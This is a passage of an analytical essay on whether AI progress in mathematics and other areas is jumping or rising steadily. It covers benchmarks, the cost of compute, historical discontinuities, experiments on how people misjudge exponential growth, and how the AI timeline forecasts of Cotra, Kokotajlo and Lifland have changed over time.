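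The criticism is right, but the post then treats the flattening as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, had risen from about 12% to 94%. Because the maximum is 100%, they had to flatten after that, however fast the models were improving.

Binder's list is also a test of this kind, with 100 questions and a score of 32% after six months. At 32 problems every six months, AI would finish the list about 13 months from now, so the pace can't last much longer than that unless mathematicians supply new problems. When the count slows down, that alone won't be evidence that AI has stopped improving at mathematics, though somebody will probably claim it is.

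### Telling a jump from a steady rise

If ability had jumped in the spring of 2026, one would expect the models of 2025 to have been weak at anything close to research. They weren't. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the launch page of a benchmark made of open problems, recounts that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. In July 2025, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. By the end of that year they were solving problems written so that only top experts could do them, and then a few obscure open problems posed by Erdős. The famous results came after all of these, in roughly the order that a steady rise would produce. (Epoch AI's capability index has also risen without an obvious leap.)

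Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had an intermediate stage. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, with real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis places every one of them on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October 2026, nobody had been able to rule out zeros in a band of any fixed width at the edges of the strip. Then an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The complete proof followed six weeks later. A tally of complete proofs would omit the October result, so the hypothesis would appear to have been solved all at once in November.

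But October's result also fits poorly with the view that progress is steady. Earlier progress toward the full hypothesis had been slight, and the number theorist Frank Calegari had never imagined that anyone would prove this partial result without also proving the full hypothesis.

Two other facts fit the threshold model poorly. First, if more famous problems are harder, the top ten should have been solved later than problems ranked 101 to 300, but they were solved faster. Binder suggests luck or the extra effort that companies put into famous problems. His ranking also measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, which may have little to do with how hard it is. Second, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, found in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years.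 Their chance of being resolved in a given year hardly depends on their age. If people solved problems in order of difficulty, old conjectures would be the hard ones left over, and they would be resolved less often than new ones. Luck and new ideas from neighbouring fields seem to matter a lot. AI Impacts warns that its list of conjectures is probably biased.

Better data would be cheap to collect. Someone could give the same set of open problems to every leading model since 2024, with the same budget for each, and publish the failures and partial results along with the proofs. If ability rose steadily, each generation should get somewhat further than the last, solving easier problems first. If it jumped, one generation should suddenly solve problems at every level. The problems in Epoch AI's benchmark are suitable. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians helped to sort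 them into tiers of significance, although significance isn't the same as difficulty. Binder estimates that the computing for a typical AI solution costs $110, so trying 100 problems with an old model at $110 each would cost about $11,000.

### More compute, more agents, more attempts

Better models may not fully explain the wave of solved problems. Companies also spent more on each problem, ran many agents together and tried far more problems than before.

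More compute clearly helps. On a set of logic puzzles discussed in *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best model and cost $8.08 per attempt, while the much weaker o3 from a year earlier cost $0.40. Part of the improvement came from spending about twenty times as much per attempt.

Most of the mathematics results, though, cost little. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that OpenAI put the cost of the tokens for ten results it announced on August 1 at roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 each. Binder found data for nine problems, which cost $110 on average. The companies could have afforded a thousand times as much per problem in 2025, so a lack of money is unlikely to have held the earlier models back. The main exception is the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which cost an estimated $2.7 million.

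Large teams of agents don't explain most of the results either. On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and the company said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took about three hours of computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. They say this rules out the 10,000-agent swarms that OpenAI had used before.

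The number of attempts probably matters more. No mathematician has ever been able to try 4,000 open problems in a few weeks. OpenAI gave its model about that many and got results on 372 of them, or 9%. It claims full solutions to 63% of those 372 and special cases for another 27%. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the full cost per result was $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap.

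Repeated attempts on one problem add up as well. With a chance p of success each time, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have a 55% chance of solving it at least once in 40 attempts. Repeated attempts are useful in mathematics because a computer can often identify a correct proof among the failed ones. In OpenAI's release, 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line.

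This suggests that some of the wave is a backlog. Thousands of problems had never been tried with a capable model. The first company to go through them solved all the ones its model could and published the results on a single day, which made the progress look even more sudden. If the backlog explains most of the wave, the number of new solutions should drop once the companies have tried every problem on the list, and rise again with each better model. A faster rise in ability could also have contributed, for instance if AI is speeding up its own development. The available data aren't enough to separate the two causes, because the companies publish few of their failures, and only ten of OpenAI's 372 results came with their prompts.

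### Discontinuities in years of earlier progress

Whether the wave counts as a discontinuity depends on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, expresses the size of a jump as the number of years by which progress arrived early:

D = (new level − last level) / r − years since the last level

where r is the earlier rate of progress per year. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 delivers 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything larger large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new level.

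The researchers looked at 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, and 15 had at least one equal to more than a hundred. Only ten events produced a large, robust jump. Of these, the atomic bomb made the biggest jump relative to past progress in its own field, equal to about 7,000 years of earlier gains in energy per weight of explosive. The two AI trends in the sample, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around AlexNet, had no jump of even ten years.

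These counts overstate how common discontinuities are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. The counts also depend on the curve one extrapolates. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 about five times as heavy as any before it, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

By this measure, the wave in mathematics is a moderate discontinuity. From 1975 to 2025, people solved about 1.06 of the top 100 problems a year. Another 32 were then solved in half a year, which equals about 30 years of progress at the earlier rate. But this calculation treats the whole half-year as one data point. If each result is counted separately, each is worth less than a year of earlier progress, and the wave looks like a change to a much faster rate.

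*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a jump that works just like the threshold model. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. It would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, but it couldn't, so for 16 years aeroplanes got faster without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. Aeroplane speeds didn't rise unusually in 1919, but that year an aeroplane finally had the range to cross non-stop, and it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. For the speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic, AI Impacts puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

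Grace argues that people could have predicted a similar jump that came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile was tested. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to go extremely fast to cross an ocean. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have worked out that the speed record would jump once rockets could fly far enough.

Progress in mathematics could also be partly predicted. When Epoch AI launched its benchmark of open problems, it wrote that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. It had already watched models progress from school exercises to expert-level questions. Predicting how many open problems AI would solve at once would have required knowing how similar they were in difficulty, which nobody had measured.

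## How well people and forecasters judge doubling

The lily surprises its owner only because he misjudges how it grows. Psychologists have given people similar problems since the 1970s, and most people get them badly wrong. It is harder to tell whether AI forecasters make the same mistake because, unlike people in an experiment, they aren't told which growth curve AI is following.

### Experiments with duckweed and lily pads

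In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the answer is about 22,000. In experiments like this, two thirds of participants often gave less than a tenth of the right value. Explaining exponential growth did not help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

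In *The Pond-and-Duckweed Problem* (1979), Wagenaar and Han Timmers tested whether people underestimate growth just because they are bad with numbers. In three experiments, people saw duckweed spreading over a pond and still underestimated its growth. An earlier paper by the same two psychologists found that showing people more data points didn't improve their extrapolations, so checking the pond more often may not help either.

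Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made a much smaller error in judging exponential growth when it was shown as numbers or graphs that went down instead of up. With numbers, about a quarter of participants gave the statistically correct answer. The lily's owner could use this by noting how many times larger the pond is than the lily: 32 on day 25, 16 on day 26, 8 on day 27.

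Shane Frederick included the lily pad riddle in his Cognitive Reflection Test (2005). A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The answer is 47 days, but 24 comes to mind first. Frederick gave the test's three questions to 3,428 people, mostly students, who got 1.24 right on average. A third of them got none right. Only one of the questions is about growth, and the test is more a measure of whether people check their first answer than of how they perceive doubling. Andrews University's *Lily Pads and Epidemics* (2021), a student paper, uses the riddle to explain why pandemics surprise people. Someone who expected the lake to be half covered on day 24 would find only about one seventeen-millionth of it covered, and would wrongly think the lily pads were far behind schedule.

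Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies in the United States in late March 2020, while the coronavirus was spreading rapidly. Participants in the first study saw its growth as roughly linear. In the other two, warning people about this mistake raised their estimates of the growth and their support for social distancing.

In *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (2020), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele described an outbreak of 974 cases growing by 26% a day. At that rate it reaches about a million cases in 30 days, compared with 13,000 at 9% a day. Most participants drastically underestimated how many cases the slower rate would avoid. They did better when the researchers gave doubling times (three days and eight days) instead of percentages, and the bias disappeared when the researchers asked how much time the slower rate would gain.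 METR publishes its trend as a doubling time, which is one of the more helpful formats.

All these experiments show that people misjudge exponential growth. The participants were told that the lily doubles, saw a series that the experimenters had made exponential, or judged an outbreak that was already growing exponentially. In the pollution experiment, an answer counted as wrong if it departed from the curve. Someone who answered 2,000 may have misjudged the arithmetic, or may have expected a government to act before the pollution got that bad. AI forecasters, however, have to decide whether the curve will continue. The experiments are a good reason for them to do the multiplication on paper, but don't show that anyone who expects slower progress has misunderstood exponentials.

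### AI and the pandemic in February 2020

The philosopher William MacAskill compares AI today to the first weeks of COVID-19. According to *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blog post that retells the comparison, many effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) predicted a worldwide epidemic when the virus was still confined to Wuhan. Newspapers were meanwhile reporting experts' advice that it was too soon to worry about a virus with only 300 cases outside China. If cases double every three days, 300 become a million in five weeks.

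The strongest form of the comparison requires AI to resemble a virus only in doubling. If an effect is doubling, its small size today is poor evidence that it won't be large soon. Sceptics therefore have to explain why the doubling will slow or stop, not just point out how little AI has changed so far. This argument is correct, and it answers a lot of casual scepticism. The same post concedes that continued growth was safer to predict for COVID than it is for AI. Epidemiologists knew why cases were doubling and that the size of the population limited their growth, but nobody has a comparable theory of why METR's time horizons double.

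*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) made the comparison between AI and COVID famous. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, thinks the world is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID. His main evidence comes from his own work, where he describes an app to an AI, leaves for four hours and comes back to a finished product that needs no corrections.

Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, reports that Shumer's essay has had more than 70 million readers. He objects that COVID spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. This is a strong objection to Shumer's warnings about jobs, and Shumer partly accepts it when he says that disruption will take time to spread through the economy. The objection is weaker against forecasts of what AI will be able to do, or of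 how AI companies will use it in their own research. Institutions also slowed COVID, as Spain's lockdown shows. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agree that AI completes long, complex tasks at record speed but call Shumer's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, recalls that everyone in the technology industry understood in February 2020 how fast a virus could spread, which would mean that exponential blindness was never universal.

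Shumer also wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. On OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours, agents' unaided success rate doubled between March and October but reached only 46%, though researchers may have been handing over harder work by then. Shumer did better when he declared that the debate about AI hitting a wall was over. He published that two days after the date on Ge and colleagues' plateau forecast, and METR's next results supported him.

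The comparison also relies on choosing the 2020 epidemic, in which extrapolating early cases seemed to work. Someone who remembered only the 2014 Ebola epidemic would conclude that extrapolation causes needless panic. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that Ebola could reach 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January if nobody did more to stop it. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 cases.

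### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Scored forecasts are better evidence than analogies. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in AI or another of the tournament's subjects, and the others were superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

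| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so together they provide little more evidence than a single question, which favors the experts' view of AI by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns gives about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the four questions were independent.

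The tournament's climate questions make it hard to blame the forecasters' errors on exponential blindness. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. People who couldn't imagine fast growth would have guessed too low on carbon capture as well. A better explanation is that the forecasters misjudged which technologies would advance quickly.

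Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which suits such formulas. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than the trend formula.

### Cotra's 24 hours

Extrapolating a trend requires choosing one, and Cotra's forecasts show how much the choice matters. On January 14, 2026, she published predictions for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest time horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours and 49 minutes. If the time horizon kept doubling at its 2019 to 2025 pace, it would reach a little under 20 hours by December. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real, and gave a one-in-five chance that the figure would be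 below 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above about 40.

Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours the next month, and by March she thought 24 hours was much too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. One reason was that people can split very long projects into parts. A month of programming might consist of several jobs of about a week each, and an AI that can do those jobs and manage the division of labour might be able to handle a project of any size.

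Faisal reports a working week, or about 40 hours, for November. If the trend continues, that would grow to a little over 50 hours by December 31. Cotra's January forecast would then be about one doubling too low, and her March forecast about one doubling too high. This comparison is approximate because METR has changed its tasks since January. Still, she seems to have noticed her error within weeks and then overcorrected.

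One of her other predictions was slightly too high, and another was too low. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and Epoch AI later ranked it above another model with the same score. She also thought AI probably wouldn't be able to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics journal might publish, but AI was settling famous conjectures by the summer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level problems.

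A year earlier, she had made the opposite mistake on benchmarks. Her forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost all of them, and much too low on AI companies' revenue. She had predicted $17 billion a year by December 2025 for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, and the survey that scored her put it at $30.5 billion. (The baseline it had given her may have been too low, which would make this a smaller error.)

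In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, another forecaster reports having expected AI time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. They now seem to be about 20 times as long, so the forecast was an underestimate by more than two doublings.

### Driverless cars and other early dates

Predictions about entire jobs have mostly erred in the other direction, by expecting change too soon. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised a million robotaxis for the following year. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957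 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Kevin Drum's prediction that an ordinary computer would have a brain's worth of power by 2025 was also too early, though it was about hardware rather than a job.

Driving shows why forecast dates slip even when progress is exponential. Suppose a driverless car needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles, and the public will accept it when it has a serious failure only once every 100 million miles. The distance between failures has to grow by a factor of 100,000, which takes about 17 doublings. If that distance doubles every year, the car will be ready 17 years after the first impressive demonstration, or ten years after if it doubles every seven months. A passenger who sees a car drive perfectly for an hour cannot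 tell how many doublings remain.

Radiologists and drivers also have duties that no benchmark covers, and someone has to be liable for their mistakes. Mathematics has neither problem. A correct proof is useful as soon as someone has checked it, which helps explain why AI got results there earlier than people expected.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland have published unusually detailed records of their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians, the dates by which they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was as likely as not to exist. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row applies a later revision to those dates.

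| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo started with a good record. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Scott Alexander, who worked with him on the AI 2027 scenario, called it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Lifland's views changed much more. He had assumed that people who work on AI were biased toward early dates, then badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, the same two benchmarks that surprised the tournament's forecasters.

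Their dates moved later during 2025. After an outside critic pointed out mistakes in their forecasting model, Lifland pushed his median back from 2031 to 2033 in July, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. A new model then led him to push it back again. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* adds that reasoning models had not become good at working independently without special training, as people had hoped they would, and that part of their improvement had come from giving them longer to think.

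Several newspaper articles exaggerated the delay in the AI 2027 forecast by comparing the new medians with the year in which the scenario was set. That was the year its authors considered most likely, which comes well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared.

In early 2026 the forecast dates began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. METR's newer data led him to shorten the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That reduction removes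 1.6 doublings, or about six months, so roughly a third of the change in his forecast came from his new opinion about the time horizon required.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. Progress varied widely between measures. For example, a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts notes that by the project's own estimate, AI's speed-up of software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it.

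The largest revision came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. That would put this measure five months ahead of the scenario.

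Several methods gave similar dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because much of the data comes from one company. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the simulated futures in the forecasters' model where the speed-up in November 2026 is 1.7.

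Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had implied a chance of under 4% that the speed-up in November would be 1.7 or more. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, so METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one to make the odds even. An estimate that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis is unlikely to be such strong evidence. Keeping only the futures with a speed-up of 1.7 treats the estimate as a fact instead of weighing it against the earlier odds. However, the 4% is only as reliable as the model it came from, and Lifland and colleagues list several ways that model may have been wrong. Moving the dates earlier was reasonable, but moving them so far on this evidence looks like an overreaction.

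Kokotajlo's median forecast moved more than three years later during 2025 and about three years earlier during 2026, leaving it close to where it started. Either revision may have been a sensible response to the news, but a forecast that can move three years in twelve months is too uncertain for anyone to plan around a particular year.

### Benchmarks underestimated and jobs overestimated

Since about 2020, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, time horizons and mathematics, with Cotra's forecasts for 2025 the main exception. They have more often been too early than too late in predicting when AI will take over a complete job or change daily life. The same person can make both errors. Naam says AI 2027 makes the second, because it forecasts task lengths far beyond what OpenAI's and Google's agents manage at work. AGI requires both high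 scores and the ability to do whole jobs, so neither pattern shows whether a forecast of AGI in 2027 is too early.

This record is also far from a random sample. People remember Simon and Musk because they were spectacularly wrong, and Cotra and Kokotajlo are among the few who grade their own predictions in public. Timing also distorts the record. A 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists by 2021 could be proved wrong in 2021, whereas a forecast that AI would not do so before 2050 could be proved wrong on any day until then but can't be proved right until 2050. A sudden wave of results therefore proves many forecasts of slow progress wrong at once, while the correct ones can't be confirmed until their deadlines. A fair count would need every forecast that people made on some past date, including the dull ones. The 2022 tournament comes closest, but most of its questions are still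 open.
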